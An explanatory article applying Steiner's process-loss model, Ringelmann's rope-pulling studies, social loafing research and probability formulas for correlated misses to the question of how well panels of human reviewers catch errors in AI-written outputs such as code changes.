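# Steiner's process-loss model and human review of AI outputs

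## What is process loss in a group?

Process loss is the difference between what a group could achieve, given its members and its task, and what it does achieve. The social psychologist Ivan Steiner described the idea in a 1966 article and a 1972 book, *Group Process and Productivity*, and later researchers on small groups built on it. It applies to any work that several people share, including reviewing AI outputs.

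Suppose an AI agent writes a change to a program, and two engineers must both approve it before it goes live. Each engineer is a reviewer, a person who checks an AI output and can accept, correct or reject it. Together they form a panel, because both are responsible for the same output. If one engineer working alone would notice six of every ten serious bugs, the second can add at most the four that the first would miss, so two approvals cannot be worth twice as much as one.

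Now suppose the pair notices seven problems. That beats one engineer working alone, but it takes twice the hours. The same two people might have noticed more by reading the change separately and pooling their notes. To judge the pair's result, we need to know how many problems they could have noticed, and Steiner's model starts from that number.

### The formula and the kinds of task

Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, complained that researchers often failed to separate what groups accomplish from what they are able to accomplish. He named four influences on the result: the nature of the task, the members' relevant resources, their motivations, and the patterns of coordination they develop as they work. The task and the resources set the group's ability. Motivation and coordination decide how much of that ability reaches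 the result. In its usual form the model is a subtraction:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Potential productivity is the best result a group could reach, given its members' resources and the demands of the task. Resources include knowledge, skills and tools, and how these are spread among the members. Demands include the rules the group must follow. If the AI agent's change touches the payment system and neither engineer understands payments, the pair has low potential, so a poor review is not process loss. If both understand payments but each assumes the other has read that part, the pair falls short of its potential, and that shortfall is process loss.

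Process losses come in two kinds. Coordination loss arises when members divide, time, communicate or combine their contributions badly. Motivation loss arises when members try less hard because the task is shared. Coordination loss can occur even when one member already has the right answer. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) describes a 1954 study by Torrance in which three-man US Air Force crews solved a problem together. When the pilot had the right answer before the discussion, about one crew in ten failed to adopt it. When the gunner, the lowest-ranking member, had the right answer, a third of the crews failed to adopt it.

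How to calculate a group's potential depends on the task. Steiner classified tasks by whether members can split the work, whether quantity or quality counts, and how individual contributions combine into a group result. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck list four types of task based on how contributions combine, which are additive, disjunctive, conjunctive and discretionary. The open textbook chapter *Group Performance* also describes compensatory tasks, in which the group averages its members' judgments.

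| Kind of task | What defines it | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible | Members can do different parts | Painting a house |
| Unitary | Everyone has to do the same thing together | Moving a piano |
| Maximizing | More, or faster, is better | Picking as many apples as possible in an hour |
| Optimizing | Closeness to a right or best result counts | Choosing a safe line through river rapids |
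| Additive | Contributions add up | Tug of war |
| Disjunctive | The group settles on one member's answer | Solving a riddle |
| Conjunctive | Every member has to succeed | Climbing a mountain on one rope |
| Compensatory | The group averages its members' answers | Guessing the temperature of a room |
| Discretionary | Members choose how to combine their work | A band writing a song |

A group's potential on an additive task is the sum of what its members can do alone. On a disjunctive task, it is the performance of the best member, and on a conjunctive task, the performance of the weakest. A larger group therefore has more potential at tug of war, which is additive, but less at mountain climbing, which is conjunctive, because each extra climber might be slower than the rest.

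Code review under a two-approval rule is an optimizing task. It is unitary if both engineers read everything, and divisible if one takes security and the other takes the logic. On the remaining dimension, the task is disjunctive for catching a bug, because a single objection stops the change and so one alert engineer is enough. It is conjunctive for letting a sound change through, because both engineers have to approve it. Adding a second reviewer therefore raises the chance of catching a bug, but also the chance of rejecting good code.

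Even in a disjunctive task, the group has to recognise the right answer when somebody offers it. Some answers are obvious once stated, but others have to be defended. *Group Performance* reports a study that used a puzzle about a man who buys and sells the same horse twice, in which only 80% of the groups that considered the correct answer chose it. Many bugs also have to be defended when a reviewer points them out.

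### Ropes, shouting and lost effort

The best-known figures on process loss come from men pulling on a rope. Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, collected them in the 1880s but did not publish them until 1913. Kravitz and Martin (1986) explain in *Ringelmann rediscovered* that he was mainly studying how workers push or pull loads, and that comparing groups with individuals was a secondary interest. For decades psychologists knew the result only from a short German summary published in 1927, so they mistakenly described Ringelmann as a German psychologist with an unpublished study.

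Ringelmann found that larger groups of men pulled a rope with more total force but less force per man. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports that men pulling alone averaged 63 kg, while groups of three pulled 160 kg and groups of eight pulled 248 kg. Pairs pulled 93% of the sum of their members' solo pulls, trios 85% and groups of eight 49%.

Ringelmann put this down to poor coordination, though he knew that motivation might play a part. Steiner leaned toward the same explanation. In support, he showed that the shortfall in Ringelmann's data grows in proportion to the number of "coordination links" in the group. If each pair of men counts as one link, three men have three links and fell 29 kilograms short of their potential, while eight men have 28 links and fell 256 kilograms short. Both shortfalls come to between nine and ten kilograms per pair, as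 one would expect if each pair added another chance for the men to pull at slightly different moments.

The fit is striking, but it doesn't show whether bad timing or reduced effort caused the loss. If the men's timing was perfect but each of them eased off by 7% for every companion on the rope, a group of *n* men would lose 0.07 × *n* × (*n* − 1) of one man's pull. That is 0.14 for each pair, which gives the same curve as bad timing.

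Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, found a way to distinguish between the explanations. They first repeated Ringelmann's observation with better equipment: a taut rope with taped grips, footrests against slipping, and an electronic gauge. The participants were 102 male students in 17 groups of six. Pairs pulled at 91% of their solo average, trios at 82% and groups of six at 78%, so the decline nearly stopped after the third man, whereas in Ringelmann's results it had continued.

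The experimenters then set up sham groups. A blindfolded student took the front position on the rope, and assistants behind him pretended to pull, swaying the rope by an inch or two and occasionally making sounds of strain. The student thought he was in a group of up to six but was pulling alone, so nobody could be out of step with him. Even so, students averaged only 90% of their solo pull with one imagined partner, 85% with two and 86% with five. None of the 36 students whose data the experimenters kept had suspected the trick.

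Later writers disagree about what this experiment showed. Latane and colleagues concluded that lost effort accounts for virtually all of the observed decline. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck cite the same experiment as evidence that the loss in rope pulling is largely due to coordination. The results fit Latane's conclusion better. Real pairs lost 9% and sham pairs 10%, while real trios lost 18% and sham trios 15%. The gap was sizeable only in groups of six, where real groups lost 22% and sham groups 14%. Ingham and colleagues warned against a strict comparison because the procedures differed in small ways.

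The design also did not control for audience size. Students who were not pulling stood and watched, so a man who pulled alone had the largest audience. That audience, rather than the absence of imagined partners, may have made him pull harder. Latane and colleagues kept the audience constant in their own work, in which participants made noise instead of pulling ropes.

In their opening experiment, eight groups of six male students clapped and shouted as loudly as they could for five seconds at a time, alone and together, while a meter recorded the sound pressure. Pairs produced 71% of the sum of their solo outputs, foursomes 51% and groups of six 40%. Some of this shortfall arose because sound waves partly cancel each other and people shout in different directions and peak at different moments. To isolate effort, the experimenters ran a further experiment in which students wore blindfolds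 and headphones that played a recording of six people shouting. On some trials, they told one student that others were shouting with him when he was shouting alone.

| | Believed he was in the group, shouted alone | Shouted in a real group |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 82% of solo output | 66% |
| Six people | 74% | 36% |

The left-hand column shows only the loss from reduced effort. The further drop in the right-hand column is attributed to coordination. Latane and colleagues estimated that each accounts for about half of the total loss, averaged over the group sizes. In groups of six, reduced effort accounts for 26 of the 64 percentage points lost and coordination for the other 38.

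They used the term "social loafing" for putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. The term appeared seven years after Steiner's book, so crediting him with a theory of it would be an anachronism. But his scheme already included losses from both motivation and coordination. His 1966 article lists members' motivations alongside their coordination patterns, and Ingham and colleagues, who thanked him for his advice, credit him with the claim that both determine process loss. They add that he attributed Ringelmann's result mainly to coordination. A 1974 experiment measured the two losses separately, and its results went against that explanation.

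These percentages don't transfer to two engineers reading code. Pulling and shouting are maximizing, unitary and additive tasks, in which effort turns almost directly into output. The participants were students who had no stake in the result, and nobody could identify their individual shares in the group trials. Reviewers, by contrast, leave their names on an approval and may have to repair what they let through. Latane and colleagues mention one result closer to reviewing. In a 1977 study, people judging poems and editorials reported less mental effort when they were among several unidentifiable judges than when they alone were responsible, but reported effort is weak evidence about missed errors.

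The method applies to human review of AI outputs better than the numbers do. An experimenter could give two engineers the same AI-written change, tell one that a colleague is also checking it and the other that they are solely responsible, and have both work alone. Any difference in the bugs they catch would come from the belief that the check is shared, not from poor coordination, because neither engineer is actually working with a colleague.

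### When groups beat the prediction

Steiner's subtraction allows a group to reach its potential at best. Some groups do better than that, at least when one estimates potential from how people perform alone. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck therefore use an amended formula from Hackman and Morris (1975):

actual performance = potential − process losses + process gains

The best-documented gains are in motivation. *Group Performance* cites a 2007 meta-analysis by Weber and Hertel, which found that people sometimes worked harder in a group than alone, especially the less capable members. Stroebe, Diehl and Abakoumkin contrast the conditions for such gains with those for losses. They also discuss the Köhler effect, in which a weak member works harder to keep up, and social compensation, in which a strong member works harder to make up for the others.

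Coordination, by contrast, can never produce a gain in this scheme, because the definition of potential already assumes that the group combines its members' contributions in the best possible way. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck concede that this may overestimate potential and put groups at a disadvantage in the comparison.

With gains included, the formula is an accounting identity, true by definition just as "profit equals revenue minus costs" is true of every company. Any shortfall in what a group produces counts as a loss and any surplus counts as a gain, so the equation always balances. It does not predict how large the loss will be or explain its size.

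This is easy to forget because people want to explain whatever a prediction leaves over. *Group Performance* reports a 1974 analysis in which the skill of individual players accounted for 99% of team performance in baseball and 35% in basketball, and the chapter attributes the other 1% and 65% to group process. Basketball players surely do depend on each other more, but the unexplained share also includes luck, injuries, opponents and anything else that nobody measured. Hackman (1983), in *A Normative Model of Work Team Effectiveness*, found the same habit throughout research on groups. Writers explained results by interactions that they inferred but rarely observed.

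The formula becomes testable when researchers estimate a group's potential without using the group's result. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe measuring how the same or similar people perform individually, then combining those performances according to the type of task. For brainstorming, experimenters seat people in separate rooms, merge their lists of ideas and remove the duplicates. Groups talking face to face hardly ever match the merged list, although nothing in the method prevents them from doing so. Soon after Steiner's book appeared, Jorgensen's *Group Size* (1973) similarly used the model to derive predictions for people answering multiple-choice questions.

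Whether a group shows process gain or loss depends on the baseline. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), teams made up of copies of a small language model solved hard arithmetic problems. Accuracy started at about 10% and rose by 16.4 percentage points when the copies read each other's answers and revised their own. In a matched control, where each copy revised its answer without seeing any others, accuracy rose by 18.2 points. The team therefore shows a large process gain over its first answers, but a negligible loss of under two points against the control. The improvement came from revising, and seeing other answers added nothing. A panel of human reviewers that beats a single quick reading could likewise owe its success to a second look rather than to working together.

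Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, report a loss in mixed teams. An AI agent working alone on archaeological data scored 0.71 out of 1, but a team of the agent and two simulated human partners, a data specialist and a researcher, scored 0.63. The team could have let the agent submit its own answer, so 0.71 is a fair lower limit for the team's potential, though the drop of 0.08 is not certain because the agent's score has a standard error of 0.05. The three-member team's score rose by 0.13 when its members first agreed who knew what and who had to approve which step. This is stronger evidence of a loss, because the members and tasks stayed the same. However, a language model played the human partners, and nobody knows whether a model makes less effort in a group as a person does, so the result is at most evidence about coordination.

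For the two engineers, a proper test would start with a solo baseline, which measures how well comparable people do the same check alone. One would plant known bugs in AI-written changes, give the changes to engineers working separately, and record which bugs each engineer finds as well as how many. If two people would each have missed the same bug alone, their missing it together reflects a shared blind spot, and a calculation that ignores this will wrongly count it as process loss.

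## How well could several reviewers do, at best?

A panel's potential depends on its combination rule, which turns several reviewers' verdicts into one decision. When two engineers review an AI-written change, the kind of task they are doing, in Steiner's sense, depends on what happens if only one of them objects, not on how carefully they read the change.

If two reviewers each take half of a backlog, the task is additive. They get through twice as many changes in an hour, but each change still has only one reader, so the share of bugs they catch stays the same. They aren't a panel, since they don't share responsibility for any one change.

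If both reviewers read everything and the team rejects a change whenever either objects, the team is using the two-approval rule again, which is disjunctive for catching bugs and conjunctive for clearing sound changes. If the team rejects a change only when both object, this is reversed, because both must notice a bug to catch it, while either can clear a change alone.

Some teams average their reviewers' scores, which makes the task compensatory. Averaging suits questions of degree, such as how clearly an AI has summarised a report, because one reviewer's harshness offsets another's leniency. The University of Oregon's *Task performance* therefore predicts that an averaging group will do better than most of its members.

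Averaging works badly when only one person has seen a fatal error. Suppose three reviewers rate the risk of a change from 0 to 10, and the team rejects anything that averages 5 or more. One reviewer finds a hole in the login code and rates the change 9. The other two miss it and each rate the change 1. The average is 3.7, so the change goes live. The University of Oregon's *Group Problem Solving* lists this mistake, treating a disjunctive task as a compensatory one, among the typical problems of groups.

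### Formulas for independent reviewers

A reviewer's hit rate, *h*, is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags. A miss is a faulty output that the reviewer doesn't flag. Assume for now that *n* equally good reviewers work separately and make their mistakes independently, so a faulty output that one reviewer misses is no harder than any other for the next to catch.

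Under "reject if anyone objects", a faulty output gets through only if all *n* reviewers miss it. Each misses it with probability 1 − *h*, which gives

hits = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ, false alarms = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If everyone must object, the rates are

hits = *h*ⁿ, false alarms = *f*ⁿ

A majority of three objects when all three do, or when exactly two do, which can happen in three ways:

hits = *h*³ + 3*h*²(1 − *h*), false alarms = *f*³ + 3*f*²(1 − *f*)

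If each reviewer catches 60% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, two reviewers together catch 84% and wrongly flag 9.75% when one objection is enough to flag an output. When both must object, they catch 36% and wrongly flag 0.25%. A majority of three catches 64.8% and wrongly flags about 0.7%. The table applies these rates to 100 outputs, 10 of them faulty. Its counts are averages over many such batches, so some are fractions.

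| Rule | Checks made | Faulty outputs caught, of 10 | Sound outputs blocked, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 100 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Two, anyone objects | 200 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| Two, both must object | 200 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Three, majority objects | 300 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Three, anyone objects | 300 | 9.4 | 12.8 |

On any single output, a disjunctive group can do only as well as its best member. But different reviewers are best on different outputs, so over a batch the group can do better than any one member. The gain from each added reviewer shrinks as the group grows. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck give the example of a problem that each person has an even chance of solving, where adding a third person helps a good deal but adding a twenty-first hardly helps.

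The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Under "anyone objects", the second reviewer catches 2.4 more faulty outputs and blocks 4.3 more sound ones. Leaving aside the extra hours, that is worth it if missing a faulty output does at least 1.8 times as much harm as blocking a sound one. Counting wrong decisions can mislead. "Both must object" leads to fewer wrong decisions than a single reviewer, 6.6 against 8.5, because sound outputs are so common, but it lets through more than six of the ten faulty ones.

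The majority rule catches barely more errors than one reviewer but raises about a seventh as many false alarms. When the first two reviewers agree, a third can't change the outcome, so the team needs a third only when they disagree. That happens on about 13 of the 100 outputs, so the team makes about 213 checks instead of 300.

Breast-screening programmes use a similar rule. At the sites in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a woman was not recalled if two radiologists agreed there was no need, and disagreements went to one or more other radiologists. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) applies the idea to a person and a machine. They judge independently, and if they agree, their verdict stands.

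However, a majority vote can catch fewer errors than one reviewer alone. *The hybrid confirmation tree* gives the usual conditions for majority voting: each voter does better than chance, and the voters' errors are not highly correlated. For review, each voter has to do better than chance on the faulty outputs alone, which may not be the case. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. At a hit rate of 0.3, a majority of three would catch 0.216 of the errors, while two reviewers under "anyone objects" would catch 0.51. Each reviewer would still do better than chance overall, judging about 88.5 of our 100 outputs correctly at a false-alarm rate of 0.05.

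A second reading also takes time that could go to unread outputs. Suppose a team has time for 200 checks and has 200 outputs, 20 of them faulty. Reading each output once catches 12 of the faulty ones. Reading half of the outputs twice catches 8.4 and leaves ten faulty outputs in the unread half. So when a backlog is too large to read everything once, reviewers catch more errors by dividing it between them than by reading the same outputs twice.

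### When reviewers miss the same errors

Everything so far has relied on independence. Now suppose that 30% of errors are invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because they involve a payment rule that nobody on the team knows, and that each reviewer catches six sevenths of the rest. One reviewer's hit rate is 0.7 × 6/7, which is still 0.6, so testing people one at a time and comparing their scores would reveal nothing unusual. But two reviewers under "anyone objects" now reach only

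0.7 × (1 − 1/7 × 1/7) ≈ 0.69

instead of 0.84. A third raises this to just under 0.70, and no number of similar reviewers can get past 0.70.

More generally, let φ be the correlation between two reviewers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two always miss the same errors. The pair's hit rate under "anyone objects" is then

1 − (1 − *h*)² − φ*h*(1 − *h*)

For *h* = 0.6, that is 0.84 − 0.24φ, so correlated misses lower the pair's hit rate when one objection is enough. The example with the invisible errors corresponds to a φ of about 0.64. If both reviewers must object, the same term is added instead of subtracted, so correlated misses raise the hit rate, in this example from 0.36 to 0.51.

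The two reviewers' potential is 0.69, and the figure of 0.84 was a miscalculation. Even if they worked separately, tried as hard as they could and had their notes merged perfectly, they would catch only 0.69 of the errors, so the drop from 0.84 is not process loss. If such a pair in fact catches 0.65 of the errors, its process loss is 0.04, not 0.19.

Mixing up the two leads to the wrong remedy, and the pair's result alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Another pair might have no shared blind spots but ease off because each member knows a colleague is also checking. If each member's hit rate falls from 0.60 to 0.44, this pair also catches 0.69 of the errors. Making its members individually accountable could bring the pair back to 0.84. The pair with shared blind spots would gain only about one percentage point, even if both members paid perfect attention to the errors they can see.

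The reviewers' separate lists overlap more in the pair with the blind spots. Of ten errors, about five appear on both reviewers' lists in that pair, compared with only about two in the pair that has eased off.

Adding a reviewer with different blind spots would help the first pair more than extra effort would. Suppose the second reviewer catches only half of all errors, including half of those the first reviewer misses. The pair then reaches 0.80, so a weaker reviewer with different blind spots adds more than one who is as able as the first but misses the same errors.

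### How independent are real reviewers?

The clearest evidence about people comes from *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital judged 30 chest scans as benign or malignant. The trainees worked alone, and a computer later combined their verdicts into every possible committee of three. Unaided trainees were right 67.8% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the committees would have been right 75.6% of the time, but they reached only 70.5%, about a third of the expected gain. Poor coordination and loafing cannot explain the gap, because the committee members never worked together. Part of it surely arose because some scans were hard for everyone, as the researchers had chosen ten easy, ten medium and ten hard cases.

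Results for chest X-rays are similar. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* includes a 2001 study by Quekel and colleagues in which a single reader detected 33% of lung cancers and two readers who couldn't see each other's findings detected 46%. If their misses had been statistically independent and either reader's suspicion counted as a detection, two readers would have detected about 55%. The shortfall corresponds to a correlation (φ) of roughly 0.4 between their misses.

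Researchers have measured the same thing more often in AI systems, because they can run a whole panel on thousands of items. For averages and votes, they often express the result as the number of independent judges to which a panel of *k* judges is equivalent:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

where φ is now the average correlation between the errors of any two judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right 72% of the time, when independent judges of the same quality would have managed about 94%. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same kind of task and still got only about two effective votes.

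Kohli also tried cleverer ways of combining the verdicts, such as giving the more accurate models more weight. The reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap. One would expect this if the panel's potential is low, because better coordination can't recover information that none of the judges has.

Human panels did better in Kohli's comparison, where ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent ones. But Kohli took the majority view of the same pool of people as the right answer. An error that most of them shared would have counted as correct, so this method makes people look more independent than they are.

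*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that two human reviewers of the same scientific paper made the same criticism in 3.4% of comparisons between their comments, against 20.9% for two AI reviewers. Reading the human figure as a correlation would overstate how independent the reviewers are, because people who each mention a few of a paper's many faults will rarely overlap, even if they all share the same blind spots.

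Finding planted errors is closer to what a reviewer of AI outputs does. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to various AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. If the systems had missed errors independently, together they would have missed well under one error in a hundred. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something that a careful reader should have asked for. Pooling helped a great deal, but a weakness the systems shared limited it. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which pooling under an "anyone objects" rule would have increased.

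### Common-cause failure

Engineers ran into this problem long ago with backup systems. If a component and its independent backup each fail on one flight in 10,000, multiplying the rates suggests that both will fail on one flight in 100 million. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains how much this calculation depends on the failures being independent, and gives examples of what goes wrong when they aren't.

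Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one cause disables several parts that should have backed each other up. In 1982, a Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean because it flew through volcanic ash. In 1996, a guidance computer on the Ariane 5 rocket shut down because it couldn't process a number that was too large, and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds for the same reason. On a Lockheed L-1011, several engines failed because the same mechanics had serviced all three and left out the same seals.

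An output can be hard for every reviewer, so replacing one of two human reviewers with an AI doesn't necessarily help. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence from breast screening that lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

The twin computers correspond to reviewers with the same training. The extreme case is a second copy of one AI model. When Litvak ran the same models on the papers three times, the repeats found no additional errors. Even a copy trained with a different random seed adds less than a different model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two AI judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

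People who learn from the same source may also come to make the same mistakes. In a study by He and colleagues, some trainees learned from example scans on which an AI had marked the suspicious spot and estimated the risk of cancer. Working unaided afterwards, these trainees were right 71.0% of the time, more often than the others, and their committees improved to 73.3%. But the gap between the committees' accuracy and the accuracy expected if their members made independent errors widened from 5.1 to 6.4 percentage points. After the shared training, a second opinion therefore added a little less than the trainees' individual scores would suggest.

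Shared instructions can lead reviewers to catch and miss the same errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a single call to a language model and an AI agent with tools used the same prompt, and their detections of planted errors had a correlation of 0.48. The agent's correlation with a differently built reviewer was 0.27, and close to zero for errors in citations and numbers. A shared checklist might have a similar effect on human reviewers, but this experiment tested only AI reviewers.

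Shared AI advice is a more worrying possibility, because two engineers who both read an AI's summary calling the payment code safe may both skip that code. In the experiments in *Do as AI say*, physicians at every level of expertise often failed to reject inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a person. Two doctors who receive the same wrong advice can therefore make the same mistake without speaking to each other.

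Consulting different AIs only partly protects against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to err together, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3.

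Whether people adopt these shared errors is less certain. Spiro tested whether forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved toward the models' views after ChatGPT came out, and found no shift beyond their general movement toward the truth. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, and the forecasters were skilled and outperformed the models.

In He and colleagues' experiment, AI advice during the task even narrowed the gap between the committees' accuracy and the independent ideal, to 2.3 points. Trainees who saw the AI's estimate while judging each scan were right 75.5% of the time, and their committees were right 82.6% of the time. The AI was wrong on 5 of the 30 scans, but the trainees disagreed with it in two thirds of their verdicts on those scans.

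Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, likewise found that pooling British family doctors' diagnoses still helped when a computer had given them all suggestions, and that combining pooling with the computer's suggestions worked best. But the computer listed several possible diagnoses, which probably leaves more room for disagreement than a single verdict.

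So shared advice creates a shared blind spot only when reviewers follow it where it is wrong. Trainees who had the scan in front of them and could win a prize for accuracy often noticed bad advice. An engineer who reads an AI's summary instead of the code has much less chance to notice its errors.

Engineers reduce common causes of failure by building backups differently, which they call design diversity. Downer reports that in experiments, this has proved safer than using identical backups, but less safe than true independence would be. Airlines must also have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine of a twin-engined plane that crosses oceans. Li and colleagues found a similar benefit in AI panels, where swapping one or two of the most accurate models for less accurate ones with different errors raised the panel's effective size by 25% to 56% and slightly improved its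 accuracy.

Human backups, unlike engines, are prone to what Downer, citing the political scientist Scott Sagan, calls "social shirking", in which each of two people responsible for a task relies on the other to do what they leave undone. Training reviewers differently does not prevent this. Shirking lowers each reviewer's hit rate, but all of the formulas above use the same hit rate for a reviewer in a panel as for one working alone.

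## Why would a reviewer try less hard when others share the check?

Experiments on groups suggest that people often try less hard when they share a task, an effect called social loafing, though they sometimes try harder. In 1993, the psychologists Steven Karau and Kipling Williams published the collective effort model, the best-known attempt to predict which will happen.

### The collective effort model

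The model builds on expectancy theory, an older account of motivation. As Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, summarises that theory, people work toward an outcome if they value it and believe that what they do affects it. In a group, more has to go right between a person's effort and the reward. For an engineer who shares a code review, the steps are:

1. Reading more carefully makes the engineer more likely to notice a bug.
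2. Noticing the bug changes what the panel decides.
3. The panel's decision brings something the engineer values, such as a product that works, a manager's respect or a quiet night on call.

The steps combine roughly like a multiplication, so if one is close to zero, the engineer has little reason to try, however strong the others are. An engineer who can't understand payment code gains nothing by staring at it longer, whether working alone or with others. Sharing the check weakens the later steps, because a colleague may catch the bug anyway and nobody may know who read carefully.

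Karau and Williams tested the model with a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 78 studies. On average, people tried 0.44 standard deviations less hard on shared tasks than on individual ones. If effort follows a bell curve, the average person working alone tries harder than about two thirds of those sharing the task. People loafed less when someone could evaluate each person's work, when they expected their co-workers to do badly, when their own contribution was not redundant, and when the task meant something to them.

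A later and larger meta-analysis, *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?* (Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier, 2021), analysed 622 effects from research on both losses and gains in effort, and found no overall effect of teamwork on effort. People tried harder or less hard depending mainly on whether the team could do without their contribution and whether they could compare themselves with others. Whether their work could be evaluated also mattered.

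The two averages conflict less than they seem to, because each depends on which experiments researchers chose to run. Many of the experiments Karau and Williams collected used conditions that encourage loafing. Neither 0.44 nor zero is a forecast for a review team, and the conditions that change the effect are more useful for predicting loafing there.

### Can anyone trace a miss?

In a 1981 experiment that Shepperd describes, students again shouted less when they thought others were shouting with them. But when the experimenters gave each student a microphone and said they could tell how loudly each one shouted, the students shouted equally loudly in all conditions.

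However, being identifiable makes people try harder only if they think their work can be compared with others'. In a 1985 experiment by Harkins and Jackson, students listed uses for a knife. Some believed the experimenters would know who had written which list, and others believed all the lists would be pooled. The identifiable students worked harder than the anonymous ones when they thought everyone had the same object, which made their lists comparable, but not when they thought each person had a different one.

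An approval log identifies the reviewer but gives little evidence of how well they read. If 99% of an AI's outputs are correct, a reviewer who approves everything without reading agrees with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time. The errors they miss show up only when something breaks, which may take months. The model therefore predicts that naming reviewers will do little to prevent loafing unless someone also counts their misses, for example by planting known errors.

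A panel can make individual reviewers easier to evaluate. Two engineers who read the same change are easier to compare than two who read different ones, as long as someone records both verdicts. A reviewer might then try harder on a panel than when working alone and unobserved.

People may also try harder when they can evaluate their own work. In another experiment that Shepperd describes, students produced more when they expected to learn the previous term's average, which would let them judge themselves, even if they believed their work was anonymous. But Shepperd cites evidence that on creative tasks, evaluation can raise the quantity of people's work while lowering its quality. Engineers whose manager counts their comments might likewise write more of them without finding more bugs.

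### Is the second reading needed?

People may also try less hard because their effort seems unnecessary. Kerr and Bruun (1983), in *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses*, tested this in groups of two, four and eight students. In their first experiment, effort did not depend on group size, a result they attributed to a flaw in the procedure. After they corrected it, members tried less hard in larger groups on both disjunctive and conjunctive tasks. Everyone's contribution was identifiable in every group, so anonymity can't explain the decline.

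Ability had opposite effects on effort in disjunctive and conjunctive tasks. In a disjunctive task, weaker members have more reason to ease off, because the group will probably use someone else's answer. In a conjunctive task, stronger members have more reason to ease off, because the weakest member limits the result anyway.

The formulas for combining verdicts lead to a similar prediction for reviewers. Suppose two reviewers miss errors independently and one of them raises their own hit rate by ten percentage points. The benefit to the panel depends on the other reviewer's hit rate and the rule for combining their verdicts.

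| Partner's hit rate | Panel's gain if anyone can object | Panel's gain if both must object |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 points | 3 points |
| 60% | 4 points | 6 points |
| 90% | 1 point | 9 points |

If one objection is enough to reject an output, a reviewer's extra effort matters only for errors that the partner misses, so a better partner makes it less useful. The effect reverses if both must object, because extra effort then matters only for errors that the partner catches. Requiring only one objection lets two reviewers catch the most errors, but it also gives a reviewer with an excellent partner the least reason to try.

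When errors are rare, a second reviewer's effort is also hard to see in the results. If 10 of 1,000 outputs contain errors, each reviewer independently catches 60% of them, and one objection is enough to stop an output, then adding a second reviewer stops an average of only 2.4 more incorrect outputs.

| Who checks | Errors left, on average | Errors the second reviewer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | – |
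| One reviewer | 4 | – |
| Two reviewers | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Two, the second with half the usual hit rate | 2.8 | 1.2 |

In every 417 outputs, a careful second reviewer catches one error that the first reviewer missed. At five minutes per output, finding that error takes about 35 hours of reading. A half-hearted second reviewer lets through only 1.2 more errors per thousand outputs, and the count varies by about that much from one batch to the next by chance alone. So neither the reviewer nor the manager could tell from one batch whether the extra care had made a difference.

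The second reviewer's mistakes are much easier to see. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, they would block about 47 sound outputs that the other reviewer had cleared, roughly 20 for each new error caught. Colleagues would mostly notice the needless objections, which gives the second reviewer a reason to object less often.

Only part of this discouragement comes from sharing. A reviewer checking the same outputs alone would catch an error only once in every 167 outputs, and sharing the check lowers that to once in every 417. To measure the effect of sharing, an experiment has to make errors equally rare for the solo reviewer.

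Telling reviewers how well they are doing can increase their effort by making their misses easier to evaluate, or reduce it by showing them that a colleague would have caught nearly everything without them. Kerr and Bruun examined the second possibility in a further experiment with 108 participants, and the results broadly fitted their account of free riding.

### Four reasons to hold back

Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck use "social loafing" only for people who try less hard because nobody can identify their contribution. They call it "free riding" when people do so because their effort seems to have little impact, and the "sucker effect" when people do so to avoid being exploited by others who do less.

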